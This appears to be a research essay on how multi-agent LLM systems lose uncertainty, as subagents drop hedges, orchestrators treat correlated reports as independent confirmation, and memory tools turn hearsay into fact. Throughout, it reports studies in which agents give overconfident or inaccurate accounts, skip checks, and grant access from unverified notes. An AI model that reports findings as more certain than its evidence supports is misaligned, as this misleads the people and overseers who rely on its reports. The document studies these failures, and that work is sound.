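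The end points of the 100-step chains don't matter much at this depth, because no finding is rewritten nearly 100 times. The five-step paraphrases are the measurement of certainty closest to this depth. If the share of X-ray sentences that Claude Haiku made more certain rose evenly from 20% after one step to 40% after five, it would have been about 25% after two steps and 30% after three. The first rewrite would then account for about two thirds of the shifts in a three-step chain, and for nearly all of them in the scientific findings. These were single sentences that didn't have to be shortened, so real reports may lose more hedging at every step.

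The first report is therefore the most important place to preserve uncertainty, and its writer is also the only agent that has seen all the evidence. Later agents are still a risk. They may do little damage now partly because the first report has already dropped most of the hedges. If subagents start to write more careful reports, the agents above them will have more hedges to drop.

The number of rewrites also matters more than the number of layers. An agent in the middle can attach its subagents' reports unchanged, so the orchestrator works from the originals instead of a summary. Liu goes further and recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window for whoever writes the next summary. This takes storage, and the writer still has to read the record, which is easy with eight short games but much harder with a subagent's whole investigation. Attaching the original reports takes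 less storage and reading, but it can't restore anything the subagents left out.

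## What happens when an orchestrator merges several reports?

An orchestrator can have good reason to sound more certain than any of its subagents did. If two subagents looked in different places and each found weak evidence that retries slowed the web service, their combined evidence is stronger than either finding alone. If both read the same three log files, the second report adds almost nothing, but the orchestrator may still write that two subagents confirmed the cause.

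### How much a second report adds

Suppose the orchestrator starts with no view on a claim, so it gives the claim a probability of 0.5, and one report raises this to 0.7. The odds rise from 1 to 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A report's likelihood ratio is the factor by which it multiplies the odds, so this report has a likelihood ratio of 7/3.

A second report of the same strength multiplies the odds by 7/3 again if the two are independent, which means that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely:

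$$1 \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} = \frac{49}{9}, \qquad P = \frac{49}{49+9} \approx 0.845$$

If both reports rest on one source, the second would repeat the first whether the claim was true or false. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays where it was:

$$1 \times \frac{7}{3} \times 1 = \frac{7}{3}, \qquad P = \frac{7}{7+3} = 0.7$$

An orchestrator could write "confirmed by two subagents" in both cases. Readers can't tell from that phrase which case applies, and it is too strong for either. About three in twenty claims with a probability of 0.845 are false, and getting past 99% would take six independent reports of this strength.

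The calculation also depends on what the subagents believed before they looked. If each started at 0.6 and ended at 0.7, the evidence moved them only a little, and two independent reports justify 0.78. If each started at 0.3, the same two reports justify 0.93. A report of "70% likely" doesn't include that starting probability.

Some systems combine confidence more crudely. In *MediHive* (2026), several agents answer medical questions, and if they can't agree, the agent that writes the final answer adds up the confidence scores behind each candidate. Two agents at 0.6 therefore beat one at 0.95. If there were only two possible answers, both equally likely at the start, and the agents were independent with accurate scores, the evidence would favor the single agent's answer by more than 8 to 1.

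### Do models make independent mistakes?

Most pairs of reports probably fall between full independence and a shared source. If each subagent is right 70% of the time, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, two reports that agree justify a probability of

$$P = \frac{0.49 + 0.21\rho}{0.58 + 0.42\rho}$$

which gives 0.845 when *ρ* is 0 and 0.7 when it is 1.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations in models that had to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the two subagents' errors were correlated at 0.21, their agreement would justify a confidence of 0.80. At 0.56, it would justify about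 0.75, and more than two thirds of the gain from the second report would be lost.

Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ̄*, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The ten small judges count as 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models as 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss of independence and finds that the best single judge outperformed the panel.

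Getting a second opinion from another company's model didn't help much. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, though the small models were wrong much more often. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which would make accurate models look wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found that label errors hardly mattered for the ten small judges, but they could matter more for the leading models, which make far fewer mistakes.

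Subagents often run on the same model, which is probably worse. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. By the formula above, three such answers are worth 1.0 to 1.5 independent ones.

Keeping subagents apart preserves some independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while agents that reconsidered their answers separately were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

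These experiments gave every model the same question, but an orchestrator often assigns different ones. If one subagent reads 3 log files and another reads the remaining 37, a conclusion about all 40 is broader than either report and may be fully justified. A subagent that turns off the retries and sees the slowdown disappear also adds much stronger evidence than one that finds the same pattern in another file. In both cases, the orchestrator can describe the new evidence in its conclusion instead of counting reports.

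### Five pages with one weak source

Separate agents can still end up relying on the same source, because websites copy from one another. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice this. It uses 100 sets of five short, model-written web pages. Each set is about a fictional claim, every page shows which of the others it cites, and all the citations lead back to one weak source.

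In one set, four pages state as settled fact that Karneth bronze, an invented alloy, melts at 924 °C. All four cite the blog of a hobbyist who melts scrap in a garage and writes that "my gut says it might be around" that temperature. The models had to answer a question about the claim and say how well established the answer was. GPT-4o-mini called the figure "well established, as it is widely documented across multiple sources".

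A model could avoid this mistake by treating every claim as unreliable, so Jiao and colleagues also wrote matched versions of 96 claims in which at least two independent primary records supported the same statement. For Karneth bronze, these records included a laboratory report and a certified registry entry.

Seven of the twelve models presented the weak claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five did so in 0% to 5% of cases and still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest acceptance rate, partly because it detected that the pages used placeholder web addresses.

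Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that accepted a weak claim cited agreement among several sources. This is the same mistake as multiplying the odds by 7/3 for every report. Five pages of that strength would justify 98.6% confidence if they were independent, but only 70% if they all depended on one source.

Whether GPT-4.1 accepted a weak claim seemed to depend on how the pages cited one another. It accepted 33 of 34 weak claims when the pages formed a chain, each citing the next, but only 7 of 33 when every page cited the weak source directly. The claims differed between these groups, so the comparison isn't exact, but a longer chain is plausibly harder to trace.

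The exact percentages also depend on which model wrote the pages. The five commercial models that accepted weak claims most often averaged 67% on the original sets, which Claude Opus wrote, but 31% on sets by o3 and 39% on sets by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the ten commercial models stayed in the same group, high or low, across all three versions.

Jiao and colleagues also tested real cases of circular reporting, including the false story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of 20 as established and Claude Opus presented 1. For ten of the cases, the researchers then added the old, unsourced Wikipedia revision where the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini presented seven of the ten as established both with and without the revision. The cases are few, and a model may have learned in training that a story is false.

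### When only the citations change

The first test gave the models two warnings: citations showing that the pages shared a source and, often, wording in that source that marked it as a guess. To separate the two, Jiao and colleagues ran a second test with 100 matched pairs of page sets. They wrote every page in the same neutral style. Within each pair, they changed only two citations, so that the pages led back to one origin in one version and to two independent origins in the other.

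The figures show how often each model presented the claim as established, in percent.

| Model | First test, weak source | Second test, one origin | Second test, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
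| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded decisively to the citations. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had done almost perfectly in the first test, but here they accepted most of the claims that had a single origin. In the first test, they had apparently reacted to the weak source's wording. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote the origin pages as personal guesses, no model accepted more than 4 of 100 claims in either version.

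Accepting both versions can be reasonable. The neutral origin pages looked like registry entries, and one entry in an official registry may be enough for many purposes. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have a threshold that both versions pass. Their score also counts only whether an answer presents the claim as established, so it could miss a model that sounds slightly surer with two origins than with one.

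Still, some models failed to use a connection they could identify. GPT-4.1 correctly traced the citations in 91 of 100 single-origin cases when asked to, but it accepted 89 of the claims. Newer models may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, accepted 18% of the claims with one origin and 99% of those with two.

### Reports show less than web pages

An orchestrator usually has less information than the models in LaunderBench, which could read the weak source and see every citation. Two subagents might each report that Karneth bronze melts at 924 °C and link to different encyclopedias. The links would look independent unless the orchestrator opened them and traced their citations. If the subagents had linked to the same page, the orchestrator could at least see the overlap.

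In a small pilot by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini presented a claim as established in 2 of 30 cases and Claude Haiku in none when the pages included the original source with an explicit caveat. When the researchers left out the source and kept only the confident pages that repeated the claim, the counts rose to 23 and 5. An orchestrator would be in a similar position if the reports it received omitted the caveat.

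The orchestrator can also make reports depend on one another. If it sends two subagents similar briefs, they may run similar searches and open the same results. If both briefs mention retries as a possible cause, both subagents may look for retries. The orchestrator wrote the briefs, so it has a clue to this dependence that someone reading unrelated web pages doesn't have.

The comparison with LaunderBench is therefore indirect. Jiao and colleagues did test a model that answered from another model's briefing, but each briefing contained one claim and no model had to merge several.

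### How disagreement disappears

Merging can also make a conclusion too firm by removing reasons to doubt it. Ghafouri and Ferrara show how this can happen to a text that contains several views. In Study 3, they passed a balanced text about personal data through relay chains. The text covered the benefits of wide access, the risks to privacy, and the effect on public trust, and stated that every approach involves trade-offs.

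After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. Most of the views disappeared in the first 20 steps. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some that the models had reworded.

In the texts, views that particular people held turned into parts of a general framework. A judge model's rating for this kind of framing rose from 1.33 to 3.29 on a five-point scale. The texts didn't become much more one-sided, and the rating for advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88. An orchestrator could do the same to conflicting reports. If one subagent blames retries and another blames the database, the orchestrator might write "retries and database load both contribute." That sounds balanced, but neither subagent reported it, and the reader can't see that they disagreed.

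In Study 4, Ghafouri and Ferrara examined which arguments survive. Each source text gave two arguments for and two against either new apartment buildings or a controversial speaker at a university. They classed half of the arguments as strong, based on what people find persuasive and readily think of. They measured survival as the share of an argument's key ideas still present after 100 steps.

When all four arguments were in one text, the strong ones kept 25% of their key ideas and the weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against kept about the same share. When each argument was in its own text, the difference between strong and weak ones mostly disappeared. For example, the environmental argument for apartment buildings kept 34% of its ideas on its own, but 14% when it shared a text with the other three.

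Part of this loss may come from lack of space, because four arguments have to share one text. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, since the free speech argument did better in competition than alone (27% against 18%). But the evidence that competition hurts weak arguments more than strong ones is limited, because it comes from eight arguments and the overall difference in the effect wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

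A "weak" argument in this study is one that people find less persuasive, though it may still be correct. The log file with no retries before the slowdown might count as weak. The relay chains can't show how often an orchestrator would drop such a point, because they passed on one text many times, while an orchestrator typically combines several texts once.

Prompts for merging reports often call for agreement. In the prompts printed in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent is told to form "one final conclusion" from all the agents' responses. In *MAVEN* (2026), several agents draft answers, and a merging agent is told to produce a "consensus draft" but to keep valuable information that appears in only one draft. If drafts contradict each other, the merging agent may state the contradiction or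 choose the side with stronger evidence, and choosing a side can hide the disagreement.

The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) preserves more uncertainty. It marks each subtask as resolved or unresolved, and if it runs out of time, it reports the supported findings and any remaining gaps.

### Tests with conflicting reports

No published experiment seems to have given an orchestrator several prose reports that differed in certainty and measured how certain its merged conclusion sounded. The closest experiments score the answer the merging agent chose.

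In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a summary agent decide whether a news story was true. Seven agents searched quickly and relied on popular, authoritative-looking outlets, which carried the false story. Three others checked specialist sources, which carried the correction. The summary agent received the agents' judgments and confidence scores and was told to summarize the evidence and decide. Its verdict was wrong in six of ten runs.

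This experiment shows that a merging agent can overrule better evidence, but not why. The false story had both more supporters and more prestigious sources, and Huang and colleagues ran no version in which the true story had more supporters. The agents could also read one another's messages over five rounds, which subagents usually can't. With only ten runs, the underlying error rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%.

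In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues did vary which group had the majority. Agents had to fix a phone that overheated and drained its battery. Analysts who read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineers who read diagnostic logs found a software bug, which was the true cause. When there were seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favored the engineers' solution switched to the analysts' in all four runs. When there were seven engineers and three analysts, a moderator that initially favored the analysts' solution switched to the engineers' in three of four runs.

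So the moderator tended to follow the larger group whether or not that group was right. The analysts had all read the same kind of customer complaint, so seven of them provided much less evidence than seven independent sources would have.

Describing an agent as experienced can also outweigh the evidence. In a third experiment, one agent recommended a treatment that followed clinical guidelines and another, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. In ten runs without a description of the doctor as highly experienced, the final agent never chose the worse treatment. When the prompts for the last two agents included that description, it chose the worse treatment in all ten runs, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities can be wrong.

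A lone dissenter may influence larger models more than small ones. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) showed models the answers of seven peers and varied how many of them disagreed with a shared wrong answer. With no dissenters, small models adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time, and one dissenter made no real difference (29.2%). The rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven dissented. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time with no dissenters and slightly less often (6.0%) with one.

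Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether passing on confidence scores would solve the problem. A central agent and six others judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and a formula combined them. The table shows how often the central agent's verdict was correct.

| Basis of the central verdict | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
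|---|---|---|---|
| The six agents' verdicts, weighted by confidence | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| The six agents' text, without confidence scores | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| The central agent's own verdict | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Both, with the central agent counting as three others | 80% | 82% | 80% |

Han and colleagues emphasize the improvement from the second row to the last. But the first row uses confidence scores too and is no better than the second, so the improvement seems to come from letting the central agent contribute its own judgment. The models are old and the standard errors reach nine points, so small differences in the table mean little.

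An orchestrator that has done no research is most like the central agent in the first two rows. It may have background knowledge, but it has no evidence from the task to check the reports against. To get that evidence, it would have to open some of the sources itself, which uses up the context that delegation was supposed to save.

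## Does an orchestrator act on a hedge that reaches it?

Keeping a hedge in a report only helps if it changes what the agent reading it decides. Strong models usually act on plain expressions of doubt such as "probably". Weaker models do so less, and even strong models often treat a claim marked "reportedly" as fact.

Much of the direct evidence comes from *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), a study of agents that rely on a memory store. A memory store is software that extracts notes from conversations for use in later sessions. Such a note resembles a subagent's report because the agent that reads it can't see the conversation it came from.

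Memory software can turn a tentative remark into a dated fact. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a user mentions that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the stored note reads "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". Kwon's checking program flagged 5 of 8 notes that mem0, a memory product, had written from hedged hearsay. *Manufactured Confidence* provides weaker evidence on this point. Two products turned all five of its test remarks into confident records, but the remarks were casual rather than hedged ("FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday"). A third product, Zep, never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 attempts, but it turned "rumor has it" into one in 11 of 12.

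Kwon found that 55% of the faulty notes in conversational hearsay had lost a hedge or a source, compared with only 7% in business email, where most of the faults were details that the source didn't support.

### Flat, attributed and hedged wording

To test the effect of wording alone, Kwon put a note directly into the prompt of an agent that controlled access to files and other resources. For each request, the agent compared Alice's clearance with the level the resource required. It could grant access, deny it, or escalate the request if it couldn't reliably determine her clearance. Every version of the note described Alice as an admin, but she was a viewer, the lowest level. The table shows the share of wrong grants.

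| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "A user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

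With Kwon's mix of requests, an agent that fully accepted the note would score 0.81, because it would still deny requests that need an owner's clearance, the level above admin. The figure of 0.81 is therefore the maximum and doesn't measure how strongly a model believed the note. A score of 0.40 is about half that maximum.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a claim sounds rather than to its source. Attributing the claim with "a user states" made a large difference only for Claude Haiku, but that wording gives little reason for doubt, since the user may well know. A version with "a user thinks" brought wrong grants down to 0.00 for all five models.

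"Probably" had less effect in a second task, in which an agent approved expenses and the note overstated the remaining budget. With "probably around" before the amount, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen stayed at the maximum score of 0.38, Claude Sonnet scored 0.33 and Llama 0.30, and only Claude Haiku fell sharply, to 0.05. This may be because the agent can still calculate with "probably around $5,000", while "probably an admin" leaves a yes-or-no question open.

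A single author constructed these cases, and many of the decisions are near-repeats that differ mainly in the clearance requested. Most of the models are also old. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried in the access task, made no wrong grants after "probably", "may" or "might", and its wrong-grant rate after hearsay wording was only 0.05. GPT-5.4 mini also made no wrong grants after those three words, but its rate after hearsay wording was 0.41.

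### Why models took "reportedly" as fact

Kwon groups "reportedly" with "rumor has it" and "someone said" as hearsay, which Kwon describes as a near-universal blind spot. Most of that effect comes from "reportedly", which had a published average score of 0.78 across the five models in the table. The other two phrases together averaged about 0.19.

A follow-up tested nine such expressions on three models. All three treated "sources say" exactly like a flat assertion. "I heard" stopped every wrong grant by Claude Sonnet and none by Llama, so a phrase that works with one orchestrator may fail with another.

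In their written reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Llama didn't discuss the word "reportedly" in any of the 19 grants Kwon counted. They shortened "reportedly an admin" to "an admin", so the hedge reached them but was lost in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet discussed the hedge in 18 of 19 grants, even noting that the information came from memory and not from a verified source, but granted access anyway. Kwon counted these discussions with a keyword search, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its decision.

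Kwon leaves the deeper cause open. One possibility is that "reportedly" indicates where a claim comes from without expressing doubt about it. News articles use the word for many claims that turn out to be true. A subagent could write "reportedly" to mean that it hadn't checked the claim, and the orchestrator could take it to mean that someone else had.

### A remark that was once true

A note can also mislead because the facts have changed. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone correctly mentions early on that Alice is an admin. If she lost the role later in the same conversation, both memory products, mem0 and LangMem, updated their notes, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If she lost it outside the conversation, both products kept the old note, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

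The software couldn't have detected a change that nobody mentioned to it, but a note can at least show how old its information is. mem0's note dated the promotion to "around June 19, 2026", so Kwon's statement that the stored fact "carries no trace of its age" isn't quite right for mem0. LangMem's note used "last week", which becomes misleading after a few days. mem0's date probably couldn't have helped much either, because the agent's instructions, as Kwon prints them, don't include the current date.

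Dates can help when an agent has something to compare them with. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside the current information. Adding the source and date of each raised accuracy from 37–49% to 72–95%. The two larger models gained most, but they were also the most easily misled when the outdated note carried the newer date.

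### Labels, instructions to distrust, and a second source

A system can attach a warning to an unhedged claim instead of rewording it. Kwon compared two warnings in the access task. The first was the label "unverified", which described the record as old and never checked. The second was an instruction not to trust the record and to escalate any decision that depended on it. Kwon tested both on wrong records, where the agent should not grant access, and on correct ones, where escalating wastes time.

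| Model | Wrong grants, no warning | Wrong grants, "unverified" | Wrong grants, distrust | Correct records escalated, "unverified" | Correct records escalated, distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
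| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The label changed the decisions of the two Claude models considerably, but it did nothing to stop wrong grants by GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Kwon's explanation is that a label leaves the confident claim intact, so a model can use the claim and ignore the label. But the phrase "recorded but never verified" had stopped every wrong grant by the same two models in the first test, so this explanation must be incomplete, and small differences in wording seem to matter a lot.

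The distrust instruction prevented every wrong grant because the agents escalated every request instead of deciding it. The prompt contained no information about Alice's clearance except the record, so an agent that followed the instruction had no basis for a decision. No warning could have shown the agent which records were right.

Kwon gave three of the models a second source, a directory that listed Alice's true clearance, and they decided every request correctly without escalating any. They also followed the directory when the note had no hedge or warning. This was an easy case, since the directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative. When two subagents disagree, the orchestrator usually has less reason to trust one over the other.

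Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that more specific labels work better. They tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 350 pairs of cases. In each pair, the same claim came once from the user, which made it right to act on, and once from a source that couldn't authorize the action.

| What the agent received | Acted when it shouldn't | Acted when it should |
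|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with the source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with a label stating its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The general warning reduced right and wrong actions equally, so it made the models more passive without helping them tell right actions from wrong ones. The authority label nearly eliminated wrong actions without reducing right ones. But Zhan and colleagues assigned these labels from the answer key, and the labels concerned permission to act, not how likely a claim was to be true.

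Current models still differ widely in whether they act on a hedge. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as office assistants that could see an "untrusted" label on any record taken from an outside document. When a payment or other consequential action depended on such a record alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never used the record (0 of 566 cases). GPT-6.1 Terra used it in 145 of 214 cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 347 of 349. When a trusted record was also available and a model used either one, it chose the trusted record every time (990 of 990). Claude Sonnet 5.5 used untrusted records in 74 of 156 drafts, so its caution seems to depend on what is at stake.

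Even when all the records were correct, the three careful models completed fewer requests correctly without asking the user when the labels were visible (70% to 75%) than when they weren't (89% to 100%). Nearly half of their exchanges with the user concerned something the user had already told them. The software had merged the user's answer with an untrusted record and labeled the result untrusted. An orchestrator could make the same mistake by combining a checked finding with an unchecked one and hedging both.

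### Faulty summaries from subagents

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup much closer to an orchestrator with subagents. The researchers asked 14 models to summarize three documents at a time from a set of 30 research papers and 15 novels. The main agent could call a subagent for each document, which returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. In some runs, the researchers had replaced one headline claim with a false one. For example, they changed the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, to state that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention.

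The main agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases on average, ranging from 22.5% for Gemma 4 31B to 61.4% for the smaller Gemma 4 12B. The average was 26.8% for documents whose main claim the model had stated correctly without a subagent.

The agents didn't necessarily reject the other 60%, since a main agent that condenses five sentences also leaves out true claims. When six of the models received correct reports, they included the true claim 68.1% of the time. The same six included the false one 39.0% of the time, so they were more than half as likely to pass on a false claim as a true one.

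Seven models also answered multiple-choice questions about 60 long texts, using a subagent's reading report. With correct reports, they got 99.2% right. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence to support a wrong option, the models chose that option 94.7% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without a report. The 91.9% is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems, because some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Without a report, the models averaged only 40.3% on four-option questions, and it is reasonable for a model to trust an agent that has read the text over its own guess.

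Telling the agents to verify conflicting information lowered adoption in the summarizing task only from 39.0% to 35.2%. However, verification had little chance of helping in this setup, because a second call to the subagent returned identical text. Telling them to compare reports with what they already knew lowered adoption further, to 29.3%, but also reduced accuracy with correct reports from 68.1% to 63.7%.

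Yang and colleagues counted warnings to the user only in similar tests with web search and a code interpreter. Models warned the user in 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result. When two Qwen models repeated a false result in the code tests, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% to 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet had similarly noticed the word "reportedly" and granted access anyway.

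The false claims in these experiments were all stated without hedges, so the results show how much agents rely on a subagent but not how they respond to its hedges. They do suggest that once a hedge is gone, the orchestrator often accepts the claim and the user rarely hears of any doubt.

### What a lost hedge costs

Log loss scores stated probabilities. If an agent gives a claim the probability *q*, its loss is −ln *q* when the claim is true and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is false. Lower is better, and the loss is largest when the agent is confident and wrong. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

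Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time. The expected loss is then

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

When 30% of claims are false, an agent that states a probability of 0.7 for each claim has an expected loss of 0.61 nats. Stating 0.99 raises the expected loss to 1.39, nearly all of it from the false claims. Stating 0.5, which amounts to having no idea, gives an expected loss of only 0.69, and any stated probability above about 0.86 does worse than that.

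A sentence such as "Root cause: retries" doesn't include a probability, so the 0.99 is an assumption about how the orchestrator reads it. If the orchestrator reads it as 90% certain, the loss is 0.76, still slightly worse than having no idea.

Log loss measures how good the probabilities are, but the practical harm comes from what the orchestrator does with them. Suppose that if its confidence in a suspected cause is below 0.9, the orchestrator must test that cause before changing the web service. In the log file example, the test is to turn off the retries. The orchestrator runs the test if its confidence is 0.7, but makes the change without testing if its confidence is 0.99.

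A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if the loss from a wrong change is ten times the loss from running the test, and the test always catches the error. If running the test means a loss of 1 unit, skipping it on a claim that is true 70% of the time means an average loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. An orchestrator using the 0.99 would calculate an expected loss of only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units, so skipping the test would appear sensible.

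Under this rule, a change in confidence affects the orchestrator's decision only if it crosses 0.9. Raising a probability from 0.7 to 0.8 makes it less accurate, but the orchestrator still runs the test. Unnecessary hedges are also wasteful. If the claims were true 98% of the time, skipping the test would lose 0.2 units on average, so a "may" that triggered a test would waste 0.8 units.

Agents do skip checks on claims that look settled. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent inherited six one-line notes about a business and could open the source records of two before making a decision. According to one note, a discount had backfired and must not be used again, but a newer record had withdrawn that conclusion. The agents opened this note's source in 20% of runs, whereas picking two notes at random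 would have opened it in 33%. They followed the outdated note in 116 of 150 decisions. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show them the current record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with that record. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

Agents opened the source far more often, in 67% of runs, when the note didn't include the failure and the prohibition. The two versions of the note differ in what they claim as well as in how settled they look, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding "may" to the original note would have led agents to open the source.

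## Why do language models drop hedges?

Agents often don't check a tentative claim once its hedge is gone, because the claim then looks settled. The remedy depends on why models drop hedges. If they do it to save space, longer reports should help, but if training has taught them that plain statements earn better ratings, longer reports could be just as overconfident.

### Shortening

A sentence usually still makes sense without its hedge, so a model shortening a text may cut the hedge first. If this were the whole explanation, certainty would rise when a text gets shorter and hardly change when its length stays the same.

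*From 'May' to 'Is'* tests this in two ways, first with a regression that predicts certainty inflation from the change in length, the similarity in meaning, the model and the task. Shorter outputs inflated certainty more often (a coefficient of −0.96), but rewriting a finding as news also made inflation more likely, even after accounting for length (0.74). If the regression is logistic and measures length as a proportion of the original, halving a text multiplies the odds of inflation by about 1.6, and the news task multiplies them by about 2.1.

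The second test uses only rewrites that differ from the source by at most one word. Several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of these news rewrites, which is no lower than the average of 39.7% for all five models and all news rewrites. Deleting a "may" removes only one word, so these rewrites may well have lost hedge words even though the models had room to keep them.

The medical records support the same conclusion. In the study by Du and colleagues, 38% to 42% of the diagnoses kept in handoff summaries became definite, compared with 43% to 45% in the patient versions. The handoff task asked for a concise summary, while the patient task asked for plain language, so the task with more pressure to shorten made a slightly smaller share of diagnoses definite.

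Shortening could still matter more for subagents than it did in these tests. The scientific findings in the first study averaged 29 words, and each original and rewrite was one sentence, whereas a subagent may condense thousands of tokens into a few hundred. Belem and colleagues tested whole abstracts, but their published rates combine full-length paraphrases with one-sentence summaries, so they don't settle this.

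### Failure to recognize hedges

In a test by Du and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually tell how certain a diagnosis was, so failing to distinguish "possible pneumonia" from "pneumonia" may explain only some dropped hedges. The test used 500 items from their medical records, 100 from each of the five levels of certainty. For each item, the model saw a short passage and a diagnosis, quoted the words that showed how certain the diagnosis was, and picked a level. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

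When the same model wrote handoff summaries, it kept the original level of certainty for only 45.6% of the diagnoses it included. In patient versions, it did so for 39.0%.

The two tasks used different mixes of items, so the gap between 78% and 46% is only a rough comparison, and the types of error are more informative. In the classification test, the model was best at recognizing definite absence and worst at recognizing "possible". It ranked two items correctly by certainty 86% of the time, but five items only 48% of the time. A model that confuses neighboring levels of certainty would turn "possible" into "probable", or the reverse. In the handoff summaries, such partial shifts affected only about 7% of the surviving diagnoses, while 38% became definite because the model removed the uncertainty cue altogether.

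Du and colleagues conclude that models can recognize uncertainty but don't prioritize preserving it. This is plausible, but the classification prompt told the model to look for a hedge in a short passage. The full documents averaged 572 words, and the model may have missed some hedges in them that it would have understood if it had noticed them.

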